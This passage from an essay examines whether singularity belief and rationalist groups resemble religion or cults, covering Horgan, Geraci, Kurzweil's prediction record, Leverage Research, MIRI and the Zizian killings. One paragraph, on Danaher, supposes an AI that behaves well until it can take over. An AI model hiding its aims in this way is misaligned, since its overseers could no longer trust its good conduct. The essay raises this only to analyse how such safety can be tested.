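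Others used the essay to criticise themselves. Anders Sandberg found parts of it weak, especially on AI, but agreed that transhumanists had produced "an awful amount of badly thought out fluff", some of it his own. He feared that sloppy thinking about destiny could do harm once people had powerful technology. Bryan Moss called the essay "an affirmation of my own doubts about transhumanism" and wanted to know which parts of himself would be worth preserving forever. Sandberg replied that he would welcome more discussion of such questions.

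In the most revealing response, Dan Fabulich called the essay an excellent summary and accepted most of the six beliefs, with qualifications, which shows that some in the community did hold the views Lanier described. But Fabulich also defended the beliefs at length, arguing, for example, that scientists accept a theory only if it makes precise predictions, that a computer can in principle calculate any such prediction, and that the best physics people will ever have must therefore be computable. He acknowledged that improving intelligence might be so hard that no singularity would come soon. Members who defend a premise when someone questions it, and can say how it might be wrong, are not treating it as dogma.

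### Rapture for nerds

Many evangelical Christians believe in the Rapture, when Jesus will lift the faithful to heaven and leave everyone else behind. The science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod called the singularity "the rapture for nerds". The journalist John Horgan used the phrase as a serious criticism, and in a 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, he called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision". According to The Dish's *The Singularity* (2008), which quoted the article, he thought this longing for transcendence was understandable in a world facing war, poverty and climate change. Another article in the same issue, *Waiting for the Rapture*, made a similar point about "the creed of the singularitarians". People have always wanted to escape death, which is a reason to be suspicious of claims that they soon will.

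People judge evidence less carefully when they badly want a conclusion to be true, so it is reasonable to be suspicious of Kurzweil's belief in the singularity, since he hopes to live for centuries and to bring back his father. This reason for suspicion doesn't apply to people who expect superhuman AI to kill them.

Horgan was harsher two years later in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*. He called the movement a cult and described the 2008 Singularity Summit, where he had debated Kurzweil, as "a revival meeting for the faithful". He argued that clever supporters don't make the singularity more credible, just as clever Catholics don't make the resurrection more credible. He also wondered whether Kurzweil still believed his own claims or was repeating them to sell books and supplements. He gave no evidence for this suspicion, and it is hard to reconcile with his accusation of faith.

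Horgan's scientific objection was more useful. In response to Kurzweil's argument from the small size of the genome, he pointed out that neuroscientists and geneticists kept finding more complexity, and that medicine had gained little from the human genome in the ten years since its first draft. This was good evidence against Kurzweil's promises about health but weaker evidence about AI, since engineers can build a capable machine without being able to cure Alzheimer's disease.

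Some believers answered that the comparison was absurd because they had no god. Singularity Weblog's *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?* argued that the singularity should count as atheist, since people would use science to create real powers greater than those they had imagined in God. This does not rule out the comparison, because a belief can reject God and still give something else much of God's role. The sociologist Campa (2018), in *Il culto della singolarità*, places the singularity in a long series of Western attempts to replace traditional religion with a scientific cult.

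### Sofge, Dvorsky and Naam

In May 2014 the journalist Erik Sofge called the singularity a "faith-based initiative" in Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.* He argued that the idea came from a science-fiction writer, who cited other people's stories in support of it; that AI researchers had repeatedly missed their own deadlines; and that believers never explained how a machine would become intelligent. He compared that gap to novels in which a machine becomes intelligent while nobody is looking.

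The missed deadlines are the strongest of these reasons. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected human-level AI in three to eight years. This record is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but it doesn't show that the predicted advances are impossible, since a computer did become chess champion thirty years after Simon's deadline.

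The futurist George Dvorsky took "great exception" to Sofge's article and contacted Ramez Naam, a novelist and technologist whom Sofge had quoted as a sceptic. Their exchange, *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, showed that they disagreed less than the article implied. Naam was completely sure that smarter-than-human machines are possible in principle. He only thought they were much harder to build, and further away, than enthusiasts believed.

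Naam's best argument was about problems that need rapidly increasing amounts of computing power as they grow. If adding one item to a problem doubles the number of steps needed to solve it, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time, because ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024. Many important problems seem to be like this when the answer must be perfect, but people rarely need a perfect answer. A delivery company, for example, is usually satisfied with a route 2% longer than the best possible one. The argument therefore shows that there are limits to what any intelligence can do, but not that those limits are close to human ability.

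Dvorsky answered that a machine could transform the world without becoming infinitely intelligent or thinking like a person. He imagined a growing number of narrow but powerful programs, decades or centuries from now, and added that the timing didn't matter. But the timing does matter when judging whether the belief rests on faith, because a prediction without a date can't be disproved just by waiting. Vinge and Kurzweil deserve credit for giving dates, which make them easier to criticise than Dvorsky.

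Naam also disliked the word "singularity" because people offered it as the answer to illness, climate change and poverty, which made it sound religious. Dvorsky agreed that it was time to retire the term. Naam had also told Sofge, "We're not actually trending towards general AI", and said that engineers were only building better specialised systems. That forecast has held up poorly, since a single model now does many kinds of work.

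### Apocalypse without God

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has made the most detailed comparison. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypses and found them in popular books about robots and AI, chiefly those of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) lists four elements, adding a division of the world into two opposed parts.

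| Element | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| A divided world | Good and evil | Mind and body, or software and hardware |
| Alienation | Evil forces make good people suffer | Bodies make people learn slowly, forget and die |
| A new world | God's kingdom, free of evil | A universe of intelligent computation |
| New bodies | Glorified, angelic bodies | Minds uploaded into machines |

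Geraci (2010) notes in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* that Moravec and Kurzweil trust evolution and accelerating technology to defeat the body, much as apocalyptic writers trusted God's plan to defeat evil. Moravec and Kurzweil also expected future minds to resurrect the dead by simulating them.

Geraci called this religion using the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as the way people work out what it means to be human in relation to what is above and below them. Transhumanist groups meet this definition, but animal rights campaigns and many superhero films arguably do too. Such a broad definition makes the claim easy to prove but much less interesting.

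The comparison is also much closer for some believers than for others. Geraci chose books that promise uploading and immortality, though he acknowledged that some of their authors left uploading out. Good's 1965 argument depends on none of the four elements. The pessimists around Yudkowsky expect the present world to end suddenly, but they think the most likely result is extinction, with no new kingdom. Their view is apocalyptic in the everyday sense, but in a later book on AI in India and the United States, Geraci treats cosmic transformation as central to apocalyptic thinking.

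Geraci argued that these beliefs result from the influence of Jewish and Christian tradition and do not merely resemble it. His evidence includes a contrast with Japan, where Buddhist and Shinto ideas led to different hopes. Shinto priests blessed some early factory robots, and few people there expected robots to save them from their bodies. The contrast makes influence plausible, but two cultures are too few to establish a cause, and people without a Christian background have also wanted to live forever. Geraci conceded that nobody could have predicted uploading by studying ancient Christianity. His survey of robotics enthusiasts found that 30% had read at least one of the books, which shows how far the ideas had spread but not how many readers believed them.

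The theologian Cole-Turner (2012) compared the singularity with popular American Christianity, in which most people already expect a very different future. This could help explain why the idea is popular in the United States. Thelot (2026) continues the comparison with religion in *The AI Apocalypse*, applying Geraci's work to the newer promise that AI will repair a broken world and free minds from bodies.

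### Hughes on millennial types

The sociologist James Hughes, a transhumanist himself, used the comparison to classify believers in the singularity. Christian millenarians expect a thousand-year reign of peace but disagree about how it will begin. Premillennialists think the world will get worse until Christ suddenly returns to establish this reign. Postmillennialists think people will build it gradually and Christ will come afterwards. Amillennialists don't take the thousand years literally.

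Kurzweil's smooth curves of progress look postmillennial. A takeoff within hours, which ordinary people can neither predict nor influence, looks premillennial, especially if believers conclude that nothing else is worth doing. A small group that thinks it alone can save humanity casts itself as the messiah. Hughes did not offer these types as a refutation. He thought millennial hope can inspire useful work but also makes people prone to particular mistakes, such as passivity or too much optimism.

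That use of the comparison is modest and practical, but the types fit too many beliefs. People who expect climate change to be sudden and disastrous, or socialism to arrive by gradual reform, fit them just as well. If a singularity believer matches a type, that is therefore a reason to look for the associated mistake, but it doesn't prove that the believer has made it.

### Would the upload be the same person?

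The philosopher Diane Proudfoot examined software immortality, the part of the belief that most resembles an afterlife. Moravec and Kurzweil say that a person is a pattern, so a good enough copy of the pattern is the same person. But a computer can make two copies. If both are the original person, they must also be the same person as each other, yet they can sit in different rooms and think different thoughts.

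Christians who believe that God will recreate the dead face the same difficulty, since an all-powerful God could make two copies of the same person. Some can answer that only one copy would have the person's soul. Believers who think that people are only patterns don't have that answer, but they can say that survival doesn't require strict identity, and that a person with two successors has survived about as well as anyone could want. Many philosophers disagree about whether that is reasonable, and faster computers won't settle the question, so confidence that uploading would save one's life does go beyond the scientific evidence.

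This objection doesn't apply to most claims about the singularity. Someone can think that an upload would be a different person with their memories and still expect machines to surpass people by 2040.

### Is there any evidence at all?

The most direct version of the charge is that believers have only faith. In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (2011), Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher, and Alexander Bringsjord distinguished three grounds for believing in something important and unseen. Rationalists rely on arguments from reason, empiricists on evidence from observation, and fideists on faith alone. Bringsjord and Bringsjord concluded that singularity believers have neither arguments nor evidence and are therefore fideists. They added that even religious thinkers such as Descartes and Leibniz considered fideism little more than wishful thinking.

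Part of their case is that believers treat a gain in speed as a new kind of power. They accept that machines may come to process information far faster than people do, but a faster computer can't compute anything that a slower one of the same kind couldn't compute with more time.

The distinction is sound, but it matters less than they suggest. A machine that did a century of ordinary human research in a week would change the world without any new kind of power. The classification is also too strict. Good's case for an intelligence explosion may be weak, but it is an argument, and believing something for weak reasons is different from believing it on faith. In 2011 a critic could fairly call the observational evidence thin, but there is now a good deal of it, including the rapid growth in the length of the tasks that AI can complete.

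### What a resemblance can prove

The philosopher John Danaher observed in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) that people who compare the singularity to religion usually mean it as an insult. But the forecast can resemble a religious belief and still be true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed what became the Big Bang theory, was a Catholic priest, and the astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it sounded like Genesis. The theory was right despite that real resemblance.

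Geraci has suggested that the parallel should at least lower people's expectations. In *Engineering Prophecies* he points out that no apocalyptic vision has ever come true. This is a fair argument about base rates. If something has failed to happen on each of *n* occasions, one standard estimate of its chance next time is 1/(*n* + 2), which is about 1% after a hundred failed prophecies. But the estimate rises to about 50% if people observe evidence that is a hundred times more likely in a world heading for a singularity than in one that isn't.

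The starting figure also depends on which past predictions the forecast is grouped with. Prophecies of the end of the world have always failed, but predictions that a new technology would transform the economy have sometimes succeeded. Geraci writes that a forecast from measured trends is at least more promising than one from a vision in the night, but he doubts that the trends can continue, because exponential growth always meets limits. The comparison with religion doesn't help determine whether those limits will come before or after superhuman AI.

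How believers respond to a failed prediction is much better evidence of dogmatism. The American preacher William Miller told his followers to expect Christ's return by 1844. When Christ did not appear, many left. Others decided that the date was right but the event had taken place in heaven, where nobody could check. A singularity believer who explained away a failed prediction with a similarly untestable claim would deserve the comparison with religion.

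Danaher found a version of this problem among the pessimists. Some theologians explain terrible suffering by saying that God may have good reasons that humans can't understand, but then no amount of suffering could count as evidence against God. Similarly, if a dangerous AI would behave well until it could take over, good behaviour can't count as evidence that an AI is safe. Unlike Miller's followers, the pessimists may be describing a real possibility, since people with hidden plans do behave this way. But anyone who relies on the argument needs another test that could show an AI to be safe, such as examining how it works inside.

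### Scoring Kurzweil's predictions

Kurzweil is the best person to test for resistance to failure, because he has published many predictions with specific dates. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that in 2010 he put his own accuracy at 86%, and that some independent estimates were much lower. The 86% covers 147 predictions for 2009, most of which he had made in 1999. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong, and counted the first two groups as successes, which gives (115 + 12)/147 = 86%.

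The best-known independent scorings of Kurzweil's predictions came from LessWrong, where the researcher Stuart Armstrong recruited volunteers as judges. Their verdicts on the predictions for 2009 were split roughly evenly between right and wrong. Armstrong later had 34 volunteers assess 105 of the predictions for 2019, and they judged more than half false.

A prediction from Kurzweil's reply to Lanier shows how the scores can differ so much. He wrote that by 2020 computers would be embedded in people's surroundings instead of coming as rectangular notebooks and palmtops. A strict judge would mark this false because most people in 2020 used a laptop or a phone, but a generous judge could call it partly correct because of smart speakers and watches. His prediction that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a brain by 2020 is even harder to score, because nobody knows how much computing a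 brain does.

Percentages also don't show how difficult the predictions were. Someone who predicts that computers will get cheaper will usually be right, but deserves little credit. Kurzweil did not attach probabilities, and nobody asked other forecasters the same questions in 1999, so neither 86% nor 50% shows whether he did better than an informed guess. Getting half right over ten years may be quite good for predictions as specific as some of his.

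His self-assessment was clearly generous, and independent judges disagreed with him about far more than three predictions. He also tends to explain his critics' doubts instead of answering them. He told Lanier that he suffered from "engineer's pessimism", meaning that he was so absorbed in today's difficulties that he missed the larger trend. But he published his predictions with dates and, unlike Miller's followers, graded them in public and admitted to a few failures.

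Kurzweil has also kept the same date for his most important prediction, that AI will match people by 2029. In 2008 this looked extreme. Most of the contributors to that year's IEEE Spectrum report agreed that a computer could match the brain in principle but, by Geraci's account, nearly all of them thought it was centuries away. Many experts now expect it within a few decades, and some within a few years. So although Kurzweil was wrong about most of the details of 2019, he may turn out to be nearly right about human-level AI, and his critics may have made a larger mistake than any of his. If 2029 passes without human-level AI, his explanation will be the best evidence yet of whether he holds the belief dogmatically.

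The scoring also came from within the community. People on LessWrong organised it, carried it out and published results that embarrassed Kurzweil, the most famous believer in the singularity. By then, though, the rationalists had split from his wing of the movement, so they had little to lose by criticising him.

### Believers who accept the comparison

Some believers agree with critics that belief in the singularity resembles religion but don't consider this a problem. Giulio Prisco, an Italian physicist and transhumanist, founded the Turing Church. He hopes people will spread to the stars, meet or become gods, and use future science to bring back the dead. He openly offers this as a religion for people who can't believe in miracles. Lincoln Cannon, a founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, takes a more moderate position. In *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, Cannon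 (2011) agrees with another writer that the singularity isn't itself a religion but is compatible with religious views.

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars at Google and Uber, registered a church called Way of the Future. *WIRED* reported in 2017 that it aimed to develop and promote "a Godhead based on artificial intelligence". Levandowski thought people would soon share the world with something far more intelligent than themselves and should prepare for a peaceful transition. He closed the church at the end of 2020 and gave its funds, about $175,000, to a civil-rights organisation. In 2023 he announced that he was reviving the church.

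These cases show that belief in the singularity can be a religion, since some people practise it as one. They also suggest that it usually isn't, because the Turing Church and Way of the Future attracted few people compared with the number who expect superhuman AI.

### The charge in reverse

Transpolitica, a think tank run by the British futurist David Wood, has argued that denying the singularity can itself rest on religious attachment. Someone who believes that God gave only humans a rational soul, for example, has a reason to reject human-level machines before looking at any evidence. This motive could be common, since Gallup figures that Cole-Turner cites show that about nine in ten Americans believe in God or a universal spirit. But many religious people, including Cannon, accept the singularity, and most critics who call it a religion are secular, including Horgan, who firmly rejects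 both the resurrection and Kurzweil's forecasts.

The reverse charge, that critics of the singularity are the religious ones, is also easy to misuse. Amor Mundi (2014), a blog hostile to the movement, quoted a believer who accused Sofge, Naam and Dvorsky of "quasi-religious dismissals" of the singularity, although Dvorsky had just defended it throughout a debate.

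## Do any of these groups behave like cults?

The narrower meaning of "cult" concerns harm to members, which can occur without religion and doesn't always accompany it. Evidence that a group is a cult in this sense therefore has to come from how its members live, including who pays and houses them, whom they talk to and what they would lose by leaving. The serious allegations concern a few small groups in or near the rationalist community of the San Francisco Bay Area. Investigators have linked one of these groups to six deaths.

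### What researchers look for

Many scholars of religion avoid the word "cult" because using it condemns a group before anyone has examined it, and because people apply it to groups that have little in common. They usually write "new religious movement" instead, which is neutral but doesn't suit a research institute. "High-control group" and "high-demand group" describe a group's conduct rather than its beliefs. Some scholars object that the neutral terms make abuse harder to discuss.

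Research gives little support to the popular idea that cults brainwash their recruits. The sociologist Eileen Barker studied about a thousand people who attended workshops run by the Unification Church (the Moonies) in Britain around 1979. Roughly nine in ten did not join, and most of those who did left within a few years. The church's methods were therefore not irresistible, though some of the people who stayed may still have found it very hard to leave.

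Researchers have therefore paid more attention to what a group does to people once they are inside. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed people whom the Chinese authorities had subjected to "thought reform" in the early 1950s, described eight features of the process. They included control over all communication, constant confession, and a doctrine that counted for more than a person's own experience. For small modern groups, four signs are the easiest to check:

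- **Control of information:** whether members can read critics, speak freely to outsiders and find out what the rest of the group is doing.
- **Isolation:** whether they still have friends, relatives and colleagues who don't belong.
- **Dependence on a leader:** whether anyone can overrule the person in charge, or tell members that he or she is wrong.
- **The cost of leaving:** whether someone who walks out would also lose a home, an income or nearly all of their friends.

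Ordinary institutions have some of these features. Companies keep secrets, monks live apart from other people, and armies punish desertion. The danger comes mostly from the combination, since a person whose employer is also their landlord and therapist could lose a job, a home and medical help at once.

### Yudkowsky's warning

In 2000 Yudkowsky told the Extropians, "This is not a cult". In December 2007 his essay "Every Cause Wants To Be a Cult" argued that any group with an unusual goal will drift towards cultishness unless its members keep resisting. The essay began with a report by the journalist Cade Metz, who had alleged that senior Wikipedia administrators were using a secret mailing list and had become obsessed with banning critics. Yudkowsky argued that this could be explained without a hidden flaw in the idea of an encyclopedia, because people everywhere favour their own side and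 grow more enthusiastic when everyone around them is enthusiastic. He compared resisting the drift to air conditioning a house, which warms up again when the air conditioner is switched off.

He therefore thought it was a mistake to ask for a yes or no answer on whether a group is a cult. It is better to measure how cultish the group is, as one would measure how much energy an engine wastes instead of calling it perfect or wasteful. This gives members a reason to look for problems in a cause they admire, although the essay doesn't establish how quickly groups become more cultish or which precautions work.

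In "Cultish Countercultishness", published later that month, Yudkowsky argued that the fear of seeming cultish also distorts judgement. He thought that teaching people how to reason and talking about powerful AI both carried a risk of cultishness, but people asked him whether he was running a cult much more often when he talked about AI. He concluded that they were reacting to how strange the subject sounded. Someone who is anxious to look independent may also avoid agreeing with a group even when the group is right.

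He was right that odd beliefs are poor evidence of coercion. The argument is also convenient for him, because any group with odd beliefs can use it to dismiss the charge as prejudice. The four signs above avoid this problem because none depends on what the group believes.

### Leverage Research

Leverage Research was an independent Bay Area organisation that tried to develop a complete theory of human psychology. Zoe Curzi, a former member, published an account of it in October 2021. She described long "debugging" sessions in which people probed one another's minds, a conviction that the group had a unique role in saving the world, and great admiration for its founder, Geoff Anders. She wrote that members came to fear one another's mental influence, and that she suffered serious psychological distress for a long time after she left. Anders replied with a public letter expressing sympathy.

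The most detailed later account is Ozy Brennan's investigation *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in August 2025. Brennan interviewed ten people who had been associated with several groups, including Leverage, and also spoke to people who remembered the early rationalist community. Brennan is a rationalist and disclosed that the interviewees included former partners, former clients and the father of a friend of Brennan's child. These ties probably made people more candid, but they also mean that Brennan has friends to protect. Most of the interviewees are anonymous, so readers can't check most of the testimony.

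According to Brennan, Leverage's researchers began with Connection Theory, which was supposed to explain how a person's goals and beliefs fit together. They drew diagrams of one another's minds and practised "belief reporting", which meant firmly intending to tell the truth and then saying what they really believed. Someone who reported not loving their partner might end the relationship, even if they were only briefly irritated. The method had no way to catch this kind of mistake, because the person's own report was the only evidence of what they believed.

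When the theory turned out to be incomplete, researchers experimented with bodywork and other alternative practices. Some concluded that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions and other subconscious signals. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor. Over time, many came to believe that the occult could really manipulate the subconscious. Even deciding whose turn it was to collect the groceries meant taking other people's beliefs about magic into account. The organisation eventually split into factions that fought one another with occult rituals.

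Leverage clearly showed three of the four signs. Its research groups kept their work secret, even from one another, so the healthier groups could not tell that others were in trouble. Researchers lived together and mostly socialised and dated within the organisation. It also provided their meals and transport, handled their post, and helped them in mental health crises. Some who left found that they were helpless outside it. All of this could develop without a plan, since living together had seemed a sensible way to save money.

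Dependence on a leader is harder to establish. Curzi gave Anders an important place in her story, but Brennan's interviewees were clear that no single person was to blame. One trainer who wore people down in six-hour sessions was losing sleep to panic attacks brought on by her own sessions. Experiences also varied widely. Some research groups stayed more or less normal to the end, particularly those with practical aims, such as the one that developed a cryptocurrency. So people who had a good time at Leverage and people who were harmed there may both be describing it accurately.

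### MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality

Curzi's essay prompted Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, to publish a comparison with her own experience a few days later. Taylor's account covered MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a closely related organisation that runs workshops on clear thinking. She described colleagues who believed that AI might soon kill everyone, that very few people could prevent it, and that publishing the wrong idea might bring the disaster closer. She wrote that researchers kept secrets from one another as well as from the public. She had a psychotic episode in 2017 and argued that the atmosphere in and around the two organisations had contributed to it.

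Hundreds of comments followed. Some readers thought the comparison with Leverage made MIRI look much worse than it was. Others complained that Taylor had not separated what the two organisations did from what happened in the social circle around them. A prominent member of the community, in a widely read reply, attributed much of the trouble to a different group of friends that Taylor had belonged to. Taylor disputed this, and the commenter later amended the reply after talking to the man at the centre of that group.

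MIRI confirmed the secrecy itself when it announced in 2018 that it would keep most new research private by default. It is much harder to establish whether the secrecy made anyone ill, because psychosis has many causes, it often first appears in early adulthood, and one person's history can't show what would have happened in a different job. Leaving MIRI also seems to have had milder consequences than leaving Leverage. Taylor left, criticised MIRI at length on the community's main website, and four years later was one of the few interviewees Brennan named.

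Brennan thought that CFAR had sometimes blurred the lines between developing its courses, managing its staff and giving them therapy, but never nearly as much as Leverage had. CFAR mostly tested new techniques on outside volunteers, for about an hour each, and dropped any technique that didn't seem to make workshop participants happier or better off. Leverage's researchers tested theirs on one another for hours at a time, so they were judging results that affected them personally.

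### The Zizians

The most extreme case is a group of about ten people around Jack LaSota, a blogger known as Ziz. LaSota moved to the Bay Area in 2016 to study the dangers of AI, and attracted followers with radical ideas about AI, veganism and gender, according to Courthouse News Service's *Judge halts case against Zizian murder suspect over competency concerns* (2025). Outsiders call the group "Zizians", according to the Star Tribune. LaSota rejects the name, and her lawyers have denied in court filings that she and her friends formed a cult, according to ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026).

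The group had turned against the community's institutions years before any of the deaths. Open Vallejo's *How a California math genius spiraled into Zizian ideology and violence* (2025) dates the start of one member's troubles to an arrest while protesting against a nonprofit at a Sonoma County campground. The nonprofit was CFAR, and police also arrested LaSota at the 2019 protest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Proceedings paused against ‘Zizian’ murder suspect following competency claims*.

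The first to die was Emma Borhanian, a member of the group, in Vallejo, California, in 2022. Attackers fractured the skull of Curtis Lind, a landlord, and ran a sword through his chest. Lind shot two people, killing Borhanian. On New Year's Eve that year, someone shot Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of another member, at their home in Pennsylvania. Lind was due to testify about the Vallejo attack, but someone killed him on 17 January 2025. Prosecutors accuse Maximilian Snyder of murdering him to keep him from testifying, Hopkins reported from the courtroom.

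Three days after Lind's death, Border Patrol agent David Maland and Ophelia Bauckholt, a member of the group, died in a shooting on a Vermont highway. Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. Federal investigators say that Teresa Youngblut, who was driving, drew a handgun and fired at Maland without warning, and that another agent shot Bauckholt, who was reaching for a gun. Youngblut's lawyer emphasises that officers had followed her for days, the traffic stop had lasted 36 minutes, and agents had forced the pair out of the car. He also complains that after eighteen months he has received little of the evidence.

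Zizians are accused of killing four of the six people whose deaths are often mentioned in news reports about the group. People outside the group shot the other two, Borhanian and Bauckholt, who were members. WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reported in February 2026 that seven members were in jail in three states, awaiting trial.

| Defendant | Main charges | Latest reported position | Source |
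|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Leatham | Attempted murder of Lind, murder of Borhanian | Trial date uncertain, December 2025 | Courthouse News Service |
| Suri Dao | The same | Judge suspended the case over Dao's fitness for trial, December 2025 | Courthouse News Service |
| Maximilian Snyder | Murder of Lind | Pleaded not guilty, March 2025; awaiting trial that December | Hopkins; Courthouse News Service |
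| Teresa Youngblut | Murder of Maland, assault on two other agents | Pleaded not guilty; possible death sentence; no hearing date, July 2026 | Vermont Business Magazine |
| Michelle Zajko | Murder of her parents; trespassing, gun and drug charges in Maryland | Charged with the murders in June 2026; denies killing them | ABC News |
| Daniel Blank | Trespassing, gun and drug charges in Maryland | Released on bail, early 2026 | Star Tribune |
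| Jack LaSota | The same, and a federal charge of having a gun while a fugitive | Judge approved a competency evaluation by June 2026 | ABC News |

Lind fired the shot that killed Borhanian, but Leatham and Dao face a murder charge because prosecutors hold them responsible for a death that resulted from the attack. Zajko also faces a federal charge in Vermont of lying when she applied to buy the gun used to kill Maland, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense*. She has suggested in court filings that her father may have killed her mother and then himself.

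Authorities describe LaSota as the group's leader, but none of the charges against her in the table is for killing anyone. In November 2026 she was preparing to represent herself in the federal gun case (Fenton, 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*).

Outsiders know less about life inside this group than about life inside Leverage. Brennan wrote that it has no former members who can describe it, and that anything about its internal workings is speculation. The best-supported sign of cult-like behavior is isolation. Several interviewees noticed that people who joined stopped posting online for months, and that the next news of them was often that police wanted them for murder. The evidence that LaSota controlled the others is weaker. Before his arrest, Snyder seems to have had little contact with her beyond reading her blog. If so, the crime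 he is accused of shows how far someone might go for an idea but is little evidence of a leader's control over followers.

Brennan nevertheless considers the cause clear. Members had argued for years for an unusual version of decision theory (the study of how to choose rationally) under which a person should always escalate when threatened. The reasoning resembles deterrence, because nobody gains by threatening someone who is certain to fight back. Roko's argument about a future AI's threats also came from unconventional decision theory.

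The policy of always fighting threats depends heavily on its reputation. Suppose, for illustration, that giving in to a threat does 10 units of harm and fighting one does 1,000. Giving in to a hundred threats then does as much harm as a single fight, so always fighting is better only if it prevents more than 99 of those threats. The policy will not deter a police officer who has never heard of it.

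Members may well have reasoned this way, but the trials have not yet established who did what, let alone why. The prosecution's account of Lind's murder also doesn't depend on the group's philosophy, since people with ordinary beliefs sometimes kill witnesses too.

### Ideas, or the way people live?

Academics who study abusive groups often attribute the damage to threats, lack of sleep, isolation and manipulation, and treat the doctrine as merely a justification. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that beliefs were the main cause in their groups. Rationalists admire "taking ideas seriously", which means noticing everything a belief implies and acting on it, and "agency", which means pursuing goals even when that requires breaking rules. Brennan credits both habits with the community's early warnings about COVID-19 and AI. But if an unusual theory is wrong, a person who acts on it will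 do more damage than someone who only writes papers about it.

Taylor told Brennan that rationalists often distrust both the wider society and its experts, which can lead them to work everything out for themselves. Some do this badly, while others realise that they can't do it well and look for someone wiser to follow, so that "they do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities."

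Expecting catastrophe also puts pressure on people. If AI is about to kill everyone, hardly anything else seems worth doing, but most people lack the skills to work on the problem, so some attach themselves to any project that claims it can help. Expected-value reasoning can make almost any sacrifice look small, and an interviewee quoted by Brennan said that "something, something dead babies" can justify an awful lot. For example, with about eight billion people alive, a plan that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion saves eight lives on average, but nobody can estimate a probability that finely.

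Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, is a smaller example of this. Brennan describes its leader, Brent Dill, as an alleged rapist, and reports allegations that members had their sexual boundaries violated and were pressured to take drugs. Dill persuaded some followers that he would accomplish extraordinary things once he recovered from depression, and that any amount of time or money spent on his recovery would therefore be worthwhile.

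When a follower objected to his behaviour, Dill would ask several others to discuss it with the objector. If three of them told him he was in the wrong and a fourth agreed with him, he sent the fourth. Suppose each of four people has a one-in-four chance of taking the leader's side. The chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%, so a leader who can choose whom to send will usually find somebody. The objector then meets a supporter of the leader and never learns that the other three agreed with the complaint.

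The same beliefs also helped some people. Benton House, the first rationalist group house, recruited promising young people to a cause they thought might decide the future of the universe. Mike Blume arrived depressed, lonely and unemployed, and according to Brennan, the community helped him learn skills and become less depressed. He now works as a programmer and donates to charities for global health and AI safety. So neither vulnerable members nor belief in the cause is enough to make a group destructive.

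Brennan found a clearer difference in how members spent their days. In the healthier groups, they learned to program, wrote for the public or ran events. Members of the other groups remembered talking about psychology and one another, in one case spending ten tense hours on whether eating the last chip revealed an intention to let one's comrades down. Practical work can visibly fail, but a conversation about hidden motives has no natural end. The cause could also run the other way, since a group that is already falling apart will spend a lot of time discussing its relationships.

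The wider community may have made matters worse by avoiding troubled groups. People from Leverage had to defend or apologise for their work at rationalist parties, so they went to fewer and lost some of the outside friends who might have told them something was wrong. Brennan therefore recommends staying in touch with members of such groups and not attacking them. Brennan also suggests keeping work, housing and therapy separate, having friends who aren't rationalists, and distrusting any long chain of reasoning that would justify harm.

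### Is the wider community a cult?

Brennan distinguishes these small groups from the rationalist community as a whole, which Brennan considers "remarkably functional", apart from the gossip and quarrels found in any subculture. Brennan thinks Yudkowsky's essays attract people who want an authority to perfect their thinking and give them a role in saving humanity. But Yudkowsky has mostly avoided community-building, surrounds himself with people who disagree with him, and rarely tells his readers to do anything.

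Cade Metz, whose report on Wikipedia had prompted Yudkowsky's warning in 2007, wrote about the rationalists for the *New York Times* in the same month that Brennan's article appeared. He quoted Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, who likened the movement to cultish religions that turn people's attention from present problems to a fantastic future. Epstein was criticizing the movement's priorities, and he could be right even if every member were free to leave. His criticism is therefore much closer to the charge that the movement resembles a religion than to the charge that it controls its members.

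A rationalist replied by checking the community against a list of ten warning signs of a cult, the first list an internet search had produced. The rationalist argued that nobody can order rationalists to do anything, that members criticise Yudkowsky constantly, and that "post-rationalists" who have given up on the project remain on good terms with their old friends. The only sign the rationalist conceded was that followers feel they can never be good enough. Effective altruists in particular often feel guilty for not doing more.

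Another sign is the existence of books, articles or programmes documenting abuses by a leader or group. The reply seems to misread this as members dwelling on how critics have mistreated them, and says they don't. On the natural reading, Curzi's account, Taylor's account and Brennan's investigation all count, although two of the three mainly concern small groups.

Other readers raised some of the best objections. One answered the ten questions as a loyal Mormon might and could explain away nearly all of them. Any contented member of a group can do the same, so an insider's answers to such a list are weak evidence. Another reader thought the community was a secular religion that had "spawned cults", but was easier to leave than some groups they had known.

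A third critic found the whole defence suspiciously thorough, and readers upvoted the comment. Someone pointed out that members of a cult would be unlikely to upvote such criticism. Another reader, who had grown up in a strict religion, replied that its missionaries also listened politely to doubts but were forbidden to have any themselves. Tolerance of criticism is good evidence against control only when members can change their minds as a result. Rationalists clearly can, since many have publicly abandoned central beliefs and kept their friends.

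### How many cases would be too many?

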